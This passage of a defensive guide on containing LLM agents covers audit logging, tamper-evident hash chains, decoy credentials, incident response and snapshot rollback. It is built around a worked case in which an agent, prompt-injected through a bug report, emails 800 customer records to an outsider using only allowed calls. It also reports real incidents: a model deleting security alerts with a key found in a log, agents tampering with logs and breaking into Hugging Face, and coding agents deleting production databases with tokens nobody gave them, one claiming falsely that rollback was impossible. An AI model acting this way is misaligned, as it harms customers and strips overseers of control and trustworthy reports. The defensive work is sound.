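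Now suppose the outsider is also a customer and has planned the instruction more carefully. The agent makes two queries for 200 customers each, choosing the product version so that the outsider's address is among the results, and then emails the outsider. A name and address take about 40 characters, so a 2,000-character message can list 50 customers, and eight messages can list all 400. Every query and email satisfies the policy, so there is no refusal to set off an alert. We can learn little about this kind of theft from published success rates because, as Hempel and colleagues note, no existing benchmark builds an attack from steps that are each legitimate.

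A limit of one email per customer for each report would reduce the loss to 50 records. The gateway could also search outgoing messages for customer addresses, but the agent could encode them to avoid detection. Removing the free text is safer. `send_email` would then accept only a customer's address and the number of an employee-approved notice. The gateway would fill in the customer's name, and the outsider would receive the same notice as everyone else.

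The text of a proposed fix needs the same attention, because the agent could put the 400 records in it, and outsiders could read them if the repository is public. The agent can still send an approved notice to the wrong customers, up to 400 per report, and the gateway can't recall a sent email.

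## Audit records and stopping a compromised agent

A careful attacker can get 400 customer records past the triage company's gateway without triggering a refused call. The company can discover this only from its audit records of allowed calls. A permission is auditable if those records show who assigned the task, which run of the agent made the call, why the policy engine allowed it, which credential it used and what came back. Someone also has to act on the audit records and have the authority to stop the agent.

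### One complete record

The gateway is the best place to write the record because it already has most of these facts. For the agent's first customer query, at 10:01, the record could look like this:

```yaml
time: 2026-11-16T10:01:12Z
request:
  assigned_by: support-team
  task: triage bug report 8841
  untrusted_input: bug report 8841
run:
  id: run-5c1e
  agent: triage
  pod: triage-7d0f2
decision:
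  policy_version: 31
  rule: query_customers
  outcome: allowed
  approved_by: none required
credential: customer-db-triage
call:
  id: call-93b7
  tool: query_customers
  arguments: {version: "4.2", columns: [name, email, version]}
result:
  status: success
  rows: 200
  content: store/93b7
previous_hash: 07d2
hash: 9c41
```

The request has separate fields for the task and the untrusted input because the outsider supplied the text but had no authority to assign work. The credential field contains a name, never the password. `content` gives the location of the customers' details in a separate encrypted store. The two hashes, shortened here, make later changes to the record detectable.

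*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording similar fields for each action, including where the arguments came from, and what the model had in its context. Agent runtimes often summarise long conversations to save space, and a summary can drop a restriction the operator set earlier. A record of what each summary kept and dropped would show when this happened. The paper also cites research in which 84% to 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no control to enforce them.

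The gateway should save its decision before it makes the call, then add the result under the same call identifier. If it can't save the decision, it should refuse the call. Otherwise a full disk would let the agent act without leaving a record.

### Matching the record to other logs

Other systems keep their own logs of the same minute:

| Log | Entry | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The account `triage_read` read 200 customers | The call identifier, which the gateway adds to the query as a comment |
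| Egress proxy | The agent's pod sent 110 KB to the model service at 10:01:13 | The pod's address and the time |
| Kubernetes audit log | The scheduler placed pod `triage-7d0f2` on a node at 09:58 | The pod's name |

The database log shows that the query ran. The proxy logged the next step, when the agent runtime sent the results to the model, so its entry shows that customer data went to the model provider. The Kubernetes audit log records only requests to the API server, so it has no entry for the query. It shows who or what created the pod, and would show any attempt by the agent to read secrets or create pods. On a self-managed cluster, an administrator has to turn this log on.

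Matching audit records works only if the machines' clocks agree. Kubernetes also reuses pod addresses, so the company has to keep a list of which pod had each address and when.

Entries that don't match are often the most useful. Every query run under the `triage_read` database account should have a gateway record. If one doesn't, someone has used the account without going through the gateway.

### Why shared credentials break attribution

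If twelve agents shared one database account, the database log would not show which of them had read 200 customer records. OpenAI had this problem with its package service, although it lists "insufficient attribution" among the risks its sandbox's network controls were meant to address.

A gateway can recreate the problem because it makes every agent's requests itself. The company should therefore give each agent its own account at each service and have the gateway use that account for the agent's requests. The account identifies the agent, and the call identifier leads to the run and bug report.

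Shared credentials also make it harder to stop a single agent. Revoking the shared account would stop all twelve, so an employee who suspects only one may hesitate to revoke it.

### Keeping secrets and personal data out of logs

Logs can expose credentials that give an agent access it lacks. In one of OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated networks, the model set off so many alerts that it was blocked from finishing the exercise. It then found a key in a setup log, used it to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. In another exercise, it recovered a password from log data that a service was sending over the network. OpenAI had not intended either route and closed both.

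Operators should remove secrets before writing a record, encrypt records on the way to storage and block agents from reading them. The Kubernetes audit log needs the same care, since it can store the full content of requests and responses. For requests that involve secrets or tokens, operators should set the log to record only who asked for what.

Personal data needs a different approach because investigators may need it later. For example, the triage company would have to know which customers' details the agent emailed. *aiAuthZ* keeps such content encrypted and erases it after a set period, but never deletes the record of the decision. Each record's hash covers a fingerprint of the content, not the encrypted content, so the log still passes its integrity check after erasure. An attacker could easily work out an email address from an ordinary fingerprint by trying likely addresses, so the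 company should compute the fingerprint with a secret key.

### Making changes to the log visible

Records have to leave the sandbox immediately, before a compromised agent can alter them, and go to append-only storage, where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. During OpenAI's tests, models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used.

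A hash chain reveals changes if someone gets around the storage rules. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to find a second text with the same one. The log computes each record's hash from the record and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of text. The chain starts from an agreed value.

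Suppose the log contains three records. The first two are the agent's queries for 200 customers each, and the third is an email to the outsider. Their hashes, invented and shortened here, are 9c41, e07a and 51bd. An intruder wants record 2 to show 20 customers instead of 200.

| What the intruder changes | What a check of the chain finds |
|---|---|
| Record 2 | Record 2 now gives 2f88, but its stored hash is e07a |
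| Record 2 and its hash | Record 2 passes, but record 3 now gives b36c, and its stored hash is 51bd |
| Record 2 and the hashes of records 2 and 3 | Everything passes |
| Nothing, but deletes record 3 | The two remaining records pass |

The check in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the position of the first mismatch. To catch the last two changes, the company needs a copy of the latest hash, 51bd, that the intruder can't alter. *aiAuthZ* suggests storing the copy in a locked storage bucket or a public transparency log, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain.

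A hash saved outside the log protects only the records that came before it. If the company saves the latest hash every ten minutes, an intruder who takes over the log at 10:09 can rewrite everything since 10:00. *Agent Flight Recorder* cites forward integrity, an older technique that narrows this gap. The log authenticates its entries with a secret key, and it regularly replaces that key and destroys the old one, so the intruder can't forge entries from before the last replacement.

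A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent sent a second email through a mail account that bypasses the gateway, the three records would still pass the chain's integrity check. The company would find that email only by comparing the gateway's records with the mail service's log. The chain also can't show whether a record was accurate when it was written. Outside investigators depend on complete records too. METR (2026) and Redwood Research noted gaps in the transcripts they received from OpenAI, which supplied a fuller set in mid-August.

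Chaining adds very little delay or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a median delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event. At a million tool calls a day, that adds up to about 48 seconds of delay and 512 MB of storage.

### Detecting an attack from a sequence

Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, recommends monitoring an agent's whole chain of tool calls. A coding agent may routinely install a package, look up a secret and upload a file. These steps become suspicious when a newly installed package reads a secret and then sends data to a site the agent has never used. To detect this, the monitoring system must link the three events to one run, so each record needs the run's identifier.

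Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, matched the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules in its own products. The table gives the main signs that Elastic recommends watching for:

| Stage of the intrusion | Where it appears | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset makes a worker run commands | Process log on the node | A data-processing program starts a shell or a download tool |
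| The agent collects credentials | Process and file logs | A program reads token files or searches its environment for secrets |
| The agent uses them | Kubernetes and cloud audit logs | Rapid reads of many secrets, requests for new tokens, or new pods with access to the host |
| Data leaves the cluster | Network and name-lookup logs | First contact with an unusual site, often after the program has encoded data |

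Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 attacker events, but Elastic worked from the published accounts and replayed the attack through its software with mock data. Its mapping therefore shows that suitable rules exist, but not that they would have caught the agents in time. Elastic doesn't claim complete coverage.

Elastic is also more cautious than Borah about sequences, which it considers useful but easier to evade than a single strong sign, such as a program reading cloud credentials. An attacker can reorder the steps or wait between them. The triage company needs both kinds of rule. Its agent never has a reason to read Kubernetes secrets, so one attempt should raise an alert. Querying customers and sending email are its normal work, so only a pattern, such as repeated emails to one address after a large query, can reveal misuse.

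According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, Hugging Face's defences blocked numerous attempts over several days to make its servers fetch forbidden addresses, but nobody reacted. The security vendor recommends automatically raising an alert's priority when such blocked attempts accumulate.

A language model can also review a run as a whole. In OpenAI's new monitoring system, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more capable reviewers. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the computing power this takes at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI says the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the attack, and a new attack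 may look different.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks real but grants no access. Because no legitimate program uses it, any attempt to use it is a strong sign of trouble. The triage company could put a username and password for `old-reports.example.com` in an old configuration file in its repository. The login page at that address would refuse everyone and report each attempt. The egress proxy would also raise an alert if an agent requested that address, so the company would learn of attempts from inside and outside its cluster.

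SANS, a security training organisation, recommends using decoys liberally, including fake package registries and whole fake clusters. A single probe of a decoy produces a clear alert, whereas the agents' early probes at Hugging Face were each too minor to trigger an escalation. SANS argues that agents can't easily distinguish decoys from real systems, but it offers no test results to support this. OpenAI is also adding decoys to its research environment.

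An agent may try a decoy credential simply to finish its task. The alert is still useful because nobody gave the agent that credential. A decoy can't detect an agent that misuses only its assigned permissions, as in the theft of 400 customer records. Security scanners and curious employees can also trigger the alert, so the company should configure its scanners to ignore the decoy file and record who else knows about it.

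### Who may stop a run

An alert achieves little if the person who receives it can't or won't act on it. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the 27 June alert and advised that the run could continue. A post-mortem that SANS summarises recommends giving every agent a named human owner and deciding in advance who may shut it down. OpenAI is now defining who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart.

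OpenAI also aims for its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to act on an alert. If they had met the second target, they would have paused the agents within 30 minutes, more than two hours before the agents read 956 secrets and more than three hours before the agents gained root access on a node. But the two targets together allow up to an hour, which is long for an agent that can send an email every minute.

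OpenAI is building tools to stop all runs of one type at once and to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Hugging Face, where the intrusion took place over a weekend, says a serious alert now reaches someone within minutes on any day.

A pause does little harm if someone can undo it. One of OpenAI's monitors can pause a session and prompt the user to review it, and the user can resume the work after a false alarm. At the triage company, a mistaken pause delays some bug reports. Any on-call employee should therefore be able to pause the agent without approval, but the security team should have to approve a restart after a real alert.

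### The order of steps

The obvious response, deleting the pod, destroys evidence and leaves the agent's credentials working. The controller also starts a replacement. A better order is:

1. **Isolate the agent.** The gateway refuses all further calls from the run, and the responder cuts the pod's network access.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** The responder disables every credential named in the run's records, along with any other secret the agent could read.
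3. **Preserve the evidence.** The responder copies the pod's files, its memory if possible, and the agent's conversation to storage that no agent can read.
4. **End the process.** The responder deletes the pod and takes the hostile bug report out of the queue, so that no later run reads it.

The responder should isolate the agent before revoking its credentials, because an agent whose credentials stop working may look for others. If a credential may already have reached an outsider, the responder should revoke it at the same time as isolating the agent. A prepared script can do both within seconds.

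A responder can isolate the triage agent's Kubernetes pod by changing its label from `app: triage` to `app: quarantine`. The pod is then no longer selected by `allow-proxy`, the policy that lets the agent reach the proxy, but is still selected by `default-deny-egress`. Adding a new policy that denies traffic wouldn't override `allow-proxy`, because network policies only add permissions.

If a Deployment finds its pods by the old label, it will count this one as missing and start another. The responder should then scale the Deployment to zero, which removes the replacement and leaves the quarantined pod in place. The gateway and the proxy should also close their open connections to the pod, because some network plug-ins apply changes only to new connections. The responder should handle the bug-reproduction pod the same way.

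Preserved evidence can mislead investigators. SANS reports that the records at Hugging Face were full of the agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like hidden malware. Logs from the gateway, database and proxy are a useful check because the agent didn't write them.

### The triage agent's forty minutes

Suppose the triage company has the gateway, the matching logs and the decoy, but no alerts. The outsider has two customer accounts and has filed two bug reports. Both contain the careful version of the planted instruction, which also tells the agent to try any password it finds.

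| Time | Gateway records | Other logs |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A run starts on report 8841 | The proxy logs normal traffic to the model service |
| 10:01–10:02 | Two queries for 200 customers each, both allowed | The database logs 400 rows under `triage_read` |
| 10:04–10:11 | Eight emails to the outsider's first address, one a minute, all allowed | The mail service logs eight deliveries |
| 10:14 | A script runs in the bug-reproduction pod, allowed | The proxy refuses a request for `old-reports.example.com` |
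| 10:20 | A run starts on report 8842 | The proxy logs normal traffic to the model service |
| 10:21–10:31 | Two more queries and eight more emails, to the second address, all allowed | The database logs 400 more rows, and the mail service eight more deliveries |
| 10:40 | An employee notices and pauses the agent | The proxy logs no further traffic from the pod |

Each email lists 50 customers, so the outsider has data on 800 by 10:40. The gateway has refused nothing. The clearest single sign of compromise is the request for the decoy site at 10:14. The bug-reproduction pod runs strangers' test programs, which often try to reach odd addresses, but none has a reason to contact the decoy. An alert on that request could have prevented the second theft but not the first.

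A sequence rule that looks for a third email to one address in a run that has queried customers would have triggered sooner, at 10:06. If the gateway then automatically held that email and paused the run, the outsider would get data on 100 customers. If it only paged an employee, who took ten minutes to pause the agent, the outsider would get data on 400. If the response took as long as OpenAI's two targets allow, the pause would come at 11:06, well after the employee noticed.

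The company can use the stored query results and emails to identify the 800 customers and warn them. If every query in the database log matches a gateway record, the company can also rule out further thefts through that account.

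## Snapshots, rollback and what cannot be undone

After the triage company has paused the agent at 10:40 and identified the 800 customers to warn, it still has to return its own systems to a state it can trust. It can roll them back to an earlier snapshot, which contains a sandbox's files and sometimes its memory. A rollback can reverse almost any change inside the system that the snapshot covers, but it can't reverse external effects, such as a sent email.

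### Restarting and restoring

Operators can go back to an earlier state in several ways, which repair different things:

| Operation | What comes back | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a pod | New processes from the original container image | Files on attached volumes |
| Restoring files | Chosen files, such as a project folder | Other files and running programs |
| Restoring a volume | Every file on one virtual disk | Other volumes and running programs |
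| Restoring a process | Running programs with their memory | Everything outside the sandbox |

A restart removes malicious code that exists only in memory. But a persistent volume outlasts the pod, so if a compromised agent saved a harmful script there, a new pod that mounts the volume will have the script too.

Restoring selected files can miss part of the agent's work. In one task in *Returning to Development States* (2026), the agent's progress was in a small database outside the project's version history. Agents that resumed from a full sandbox snapshot solved the task in 4 of 5 attempts, while agents that got back only the source files failed all 5. But resuming isn't always better than starting again. On a harder set of 25 tasks, fresh attempts solved 17, while a search that branched from saved snapshots solved 6 with the same budget. If an agent's jobs are short, the operator can often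 discard the sandbox and rerun the job in a new one.

### How snapshots work

A copy-on-write snapshot saves a disk without copying it first. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that keeps the agent's files in layers. To take a snapshot, the file system makes the top layer read-only and puts an empty writable layer above it. When the agent changes a file, the file system copies the affected data into the new layer and changes only the copy. To roll back, it discards the new layer, and the old files reappear unchanged.

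A copy-on-write snapshot takes little space because it shares all unchanged data with the live disk. Suppose the triage agent has a 20 GB disk and changes 200 MB an hour. Full hourly copies for a day would take 480 GB, but the disk and 24 copy-on-write snapshots together take about 25 GB. Some file systems need more space because they copy a whole file for a one-line edit, while others copy only the 4 KB blocks that the edit touches. Because the snapshots share data with the disk, anyone who destroys the disk usually destroys them too, so a snapshot is a backup only if the operator copies it somewhere else.

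Operators can save running programs with CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), a Linux tool that freezes processes and writes their memory, open files and other state to disk. To restore them, CRIU recreates the processes, reloads their memory and lets them continue from where they stopped. After a first full checkpoint, it can save only the memory that has changed.

A snapshot's files and memory have to come from the same moment. If the operator restores only the files, a running program still has the newer contents in memory and may write them back. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking snapshots only between tool calls. It waits for current calls to finish, freezes the sandbox, saves the processes and files, and resumes the sandbox. This added 1% to 3% to the time agents needed for system and database administration tasks.

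A microVM snapshot covers a whole virtual machine, including its guest kernel. The host pauses the machine, saves its memory and resumes it. Firecracker's snapshots don't include the disk, so the operator has to save it separately during the same pause.

Dong and colleagues measured average times for several methods with coding agents. DeltaBox is their own system.

| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
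|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files, then repeating the agent's commands | Files | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| Copying files and using CRIU | Files and processes | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| CubeSandbox | Whole microVM | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | Whole microVM | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Files and processes | 0.01 s | 0.002 s |

Most of these systems save only what has changed. A coding agent changed on average 12.2% of its process memory and 0.005% of its files between two steps. A full memory snapshot takes much longer. Dong and colleagues cite a rate of about 4 seconds per GiB for E2B, so saving 8 GiB would take about half a minute.

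DeltaBox's speed matters for agents that try many alternatives and roll back after each one. All of these methods are fast enough for a company that takes a snapshot every hour. For that company, whether a compromised agent can interfere with the snapshots matters more. DeltaBox's snapshot program runs inside the virtual machine, and its snapshots don't cover the guest kernel, so an agent that took over the kernel could keep control after a rollback. A snapshot of the whole machine, taken from the host, avoids this problem.

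Whole-sandbox snapshots also keep an agent's state consistent. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) restored agents at random checkpoints in 1,735 runs, divided equally among five systems. Four of the systems save only the agent's workflow or its project files. In 84% of the runs on those four, the restored agent relied on something outside the checkpoint that no longer matched it. This never happened with the fifth system, E2B, which snapshots the whole sandbox. The researchers counted any mismatch that could change a task's outcome, so the 84% figure measures hazards, not successful attacks.

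A rollback can leave an agent relying on a security check that no longer applies. For example, an agent might remove malware from a project, scan the project and record that the scan passed. If a rollback then brings back the infected files but leaves the scan record, the agent could release the files as safe. The operator can prevent this by restoring the files and the record together, or by discarding all earlier check results after a rollback.

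Memory snapshots contain any password or token that a program had in memory, so the operator should encrypt them and give no agent access to them.

### What Kubernetes and Agent Sandbox support

Kubernetes can take snapshots of volumes if the storage driver supports them. The operator creates a VolumeSnapshot object, and the driver saves the volume's contents. To restore them, the operator creates a new volume from the snapshot and attaches it to a new pod. This restores the files but not the programs that were running.

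The kubelet can also save a running container's processes to a file. The Kubernetes project introduced this so that investigators could examine a suspicious container on another machine. An operator can restore the container from that file only if the container runtime supports it.

Agent Sandbox lets operators pause and resume a sandbox. The Kubernetes project also aims to support "deep hibernation", which would save a sandbox's state to storage. These features help an agent continue from where it stopped. To go back to an earlier moment, an operator still needs volume snapshots or a separate product, such as Google's Pod Snapshots for GKE, which saves and restores running pods.

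### Choosing the restore point

The triage company takes hourly snapshots. The 10:30 snapshot may contain files and notes that the agent wrote after 10:00 because of the planted instruction, so at 10:40 the newest snapshot the company can trust is from 9:30. Restoring it discards 70 minutes of changes, including 30 minutes of ordinary work.

The company should date the compromise from when the agent read the hostile report, which may be well before the first visible sign. The clearest sign in the logs was the request for the decoy site at 10:14. A snapshot taken at 10:10 would already have contained the planted instruction, even though it predated that request. If the company can't establish when the compromise began, it should rebuild the agent from its original image and reviewed code.

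The 9:30 snapshot also has to exist. A platform that keeps only its latest snapshot would have deleted it at 10:30, ten minutes before anyone noticed the attack. To work out how long to keep snapshots, let D be the longest likely delay between a compromise and its detection, and let I be the interval between snapshots. The last clean snapshot can be up to I older than the compromise. When someone detects the compromise, that snapshot can therefore be up to D + I old, which gives the rule:

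retention ≥ D + I

With a delay of 40 minutes and an interval of 60, the company has to keep each snapshot for at least 100 minutes. It should also stop all automatic deletion as soon as it suspects a compromise, because the investigation takes time too.

Real delays can be far longer. OpenAI's responders took nine days to find the agents' unauthorised account on the package service, and Anthropic took more than six months to find its January incident. If the triage company planned for a 180-day delay and kept every hourly snapshot, the changes would take up about 864 GB.

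The company could save space by keeping hourly snapshots for two days, daily ones for a month and weekly ones for the rest of the period. The interval I in the rule is then a week for the oldest snapshots. If a compromise went unnoticed for months, the company could lose up to a week of clean work from before it, plus everything since.

### What a rollback leaves in place

A rollback doesn't recall email the agent sent to an outsider or disable any key it copied out. If the agent created accounts or access keys at other services, the company has to find them in its audit records and remove them one by one. Missing one can let agents back in, as a leftover signing key did at OpenAI in July.

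A rollback also needs to cover the agent's memory. Many agents save notes between jobs, often in a database outside the sandbox. A planted instruction can make the agent save a false note, such as "reports from this customer are pre-approved". If the company restores only the sandbox, the restored agent will read this note and may act on it again.

Few systems offer a way to undo such notes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in agents, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered provided any form of rollback. Without rollback, an operator can still delete suspicious notes if the system records when the agent wrote each one, during which run and from what source.

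Planarian keeps the agent's conversation after a rollback and adds a description of the restored state, so that the agent can learn from its failed attempt. This helps when the agent has made a mistake. After a prompt injection, however, the conversation still contains the planted instruction, and the agent might follow it again in the restored sandbox, so the operator should start a new conversation.

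### Repeated actions and revived tokens

A restored agent may also repeat legitimate work. Suppose the triage agent sent 30 bug notices at 9:45. The 9:30 snapshot has no record of them, so after the rollback the agent may send all 30 again. Duplicate notices would be embarrassing, and an agent that makes payments could lose money by paying twice.

Recovery from a failure can go wrong whether an agent saves its progress before or after it acts. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between each action and the checkpoint that recorded it. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted before saving, and in 93 when it saved before acting. Agents either repeated an action or skipped one that had never happened.

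Payment services usually prevent duplicates with unique request numbers. If a program can't confirm that a payment went through, it resends the request with the same number, and the service recognises the repeat. This works only if the number stays the same. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that made up its own number for each transfer at a simulated bank. After a restore, the agent made up a new number for the same transfer, and the bank paid twice in all 10 trials. There were no duplicates in 10 trials without a restore.

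The gateway should therefore create the number from facts that a rollback doesn't change. For example, it could give a notice the number `8836-1042-17`, for bug report 8836, customer 1042 and notice 17. If a restored agent tries to send that notice again, the gateway finds the number in its records and returns the earlier result without sending anything. The gateway has to keep these records outside the snapshot, or the rollback would erase them.

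A number like this can't detect when a restored agent does something different the second time, such as paying another recipient under an old approval. Zheng and colleagues propose that a second model compare each call after a restore with the recorded calls. It would return the recorded result for a repeated action and hold a changed one until someone explicitly allows it. They haven't built this part yet and acknowledge that an attacker might deceive the second model.

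Restoring an agent can also let it reuse a single-use token. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a manager's approval took the form of such a token. The agent used it and then returned to a checkpoint from before that use. The approval service accepted the token again in both attempts when it checked only the token's signature, but refused every attempt when it kept a list of used tokens.

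Such a list works only if it survives a restore. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about the secrets store HashiCorp Vault in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored Vault's own database. After restoring any system that issues or checks credentials, the operator has to reapply every revocation made since the snapshot.

The agent also needs new credentials before it starts, because the company has since revoked the ones in the 9:30 snapshot. If the company uses a credential proxy, it can replace the real secrets there without editing the restored files.

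### Checking changes before they take effect

An operator can't undo an external effect, so it is safer to hold the action back until a person or program has checked it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent changes a private copy of its files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the task as a whole, including which earlier results went into each message. It saves the files and sends the messages if the task passes, and discards both if it fails.

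This check could have stopped the first theft at the triage company, because the eight emails, held together in an outbox, would have shown that one recipient was being sent the details of 400 customers.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agents completed a forbidden action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed both Cordon and the workflows, so the result is better evidence that checking a whole task helps than of how Cordon would handle an unfamiliar attack.

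An agent can't stage a database query in the outbox if it needs the answer to continue. Staging also delays customers' notices until the run ends, which could be a problem if the bug is urgent. Once Cordon has released a message, it can only keep a record to help with recovery.

Some actions that the agent can't delay can be undone by an opposite action, called a compensating action. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that starts a machine at a cloud provider and then fails a check. Restoring the agent's files doesn't stop that machine, so the rollback must also send the provider a shutdown request. The paper's prototype covers only local files and adds about 1.8 seconds to each operation.

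Planarian does this for database changes. Before the agent changes or deletes rows, a proxy outside the sandbox saves their old contents. After the change, it records which rows the agent added or altered. To roll back, the proxy undoes the changes one at a time, starting with the latest, and then restores the sandbox. If an agent changed a customer's product version from 4.2 to 4.3 and then added a new customer, the proxy would delete the new customer first and then change the version back to 4.2.

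Rollback is reliable only if nobody else uses the data in the meantime. If an employee corrects the customer's version to 4.4 before the rollback, the proxy may overwrite the correction with 4.2. Other people may also have read the wrong value and acted on it.

Planarian refuses any call it cannot reverse. That is a sensible default for a database, but it would prevent the triage agent from sending email. The company should use compensating actions where they exist and an outbox for email.

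### Agents that deleted production data

Several agents have destroyed live data during ordinary work. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building apps, had deleted a production database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit then announced that it would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

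An April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies, also involved backups. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April and says the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* says the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The token gave access to the whole Railway account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project.

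One request deleted PocketOS's live database and cut off the company's access to its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the backups were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, instead says the deletion also applied to the backups and made them look unavailable. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site and recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

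Antipov (2026), a developer, reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

None of these accounts mentions an attacker. They came to light because they were dramatic, so they don't show how often agents delete data. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 business survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an action by an agent, but most of those actions were presumably much less serious.

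### Backups the agent can't delete

The PocketOS case supports the rule that an agent's credentials must not allow it to delete backups. The operator has to apply this rule to any credentials the agent could find, because PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task.

The holder of a credential can destroy backups without permission to delete them individually, for example by deleting the project that contains them, shortening their retention period, or deleting the key that decrypts them. The safest arrangement is to keep backups in a separate account, where a backup service fetches the data itself and the storage blocks all deletions until a set date. The agent shouldn't be able to read the backups either, since they contain every customer's details.

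Deleting a Kubernetes namespace can also destroy backups, because the VolumeSnapshot objects in it are deleted too. If the deletion policy is `Delete`, the storage system then erases the saved data. The operator should choose `Retain`, which leaves the data in place, and copy important snapshots to another account. The Kubernetes project similarly warns that uninstalling Agent Sandbox by deleting its object definitions also deletes every sandbox in the cluster.

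Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when they were deleted through its website, but its API, which the agent used, erased them immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions now have the same delay. Railway has also extended the delay to backups.

As with snapshots, the delay has to be longer than the company takes to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 18:00 on Sunday. A company that is closed at weekends would discover the loss on Monday morning, about 15 hours too late. It needs a longer delay or an alert that reaches someone at the weekend. The agent's credentials must not allow it to shorten or skip the delay.

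### The triage agent before and after restoration

Suppose the triage company restores the agent's volume from the 9:30 snapshot. The agent keeps its notes in a separate database, and after 10:00 it added a false note there. It also proposed a harmful change to the repository and found an engineer's old access token, which still works.

| | At 10:40, before the restore | After the restore | What the company has to do |
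|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's working files | Include a harmful script | As they were at 9:30 | Repeat the work from 9:30 to 10:00 |
| Agent's notes | Include a false one | Still include it | Delete the notes written since 10:00 |
| 30 notices sent at 9:45 | Delivered | Delivered, but the agent has no record of them | Let the gateway refuse repeats |
| 16 emails to the outsider | Delivered | Delivered | Warn 800 customers |
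| Harmful change at the code host | Awaiting review | Awaiting review | Reject it |
| Engineer's old token | Works | Works | Revoke it |

The rollback alone repairs only the first row. The company could have started a new pod with an empty volume and got nearly the same result, because the code host has the agent's earlier fixes and the gateway has a record of its emails. The snapshot mainly saves the time it takes to set up the agent's working files again.

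Before starting the agent, the company also has to check its list of waiting bug reports. If the outsider submitted report 8841 at 9:20 and the agent keeps a copy of the list on its volume, the 9:30 snapshot contains that report as unread. The restored agent would open it again within minutes.

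## How the controls work together and how to test them

Restoring the triage agent helps only if the company also removes the hostile bug report and revokes any credential the agent could have copied. Other controls depend on each other in similar ways, so a company has to check that they work together and that one fault can't disable several at once.

### What each control does against each aim

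Suppose the triage company now uses every control described so far. The table shows what each one does against five things a compromised agent might try. "Prevents" means the agent can't succeed while the control works, and "limits" means the agent can still succeed in some ways.

| Aim | Sandbox | Egress block | Narrow credentials behind a proxy | Tool gateway | Audit records and alerts | Snapshots and backups |
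|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the company's secrets | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Reveals | Does nothing |
| Send customer data out | Does nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits | Reveals | Does nothing |
| Delete customer data | Does nothing | Limits | Prevents | Prevents | Reveals | Repairs |
| Persist after the company deletes the pod | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Reveals | Repairs |
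| Spread to other systems or agents | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Reveals | Does nothing |

Restoring a server from a clean snapshot ends an intruder's access only if the company also revokes any stolen credentials. OpenAI points out that with the stolen signing key, its agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running on the package service. A restored server would still have let them in if it accepted tokens signed with that key.

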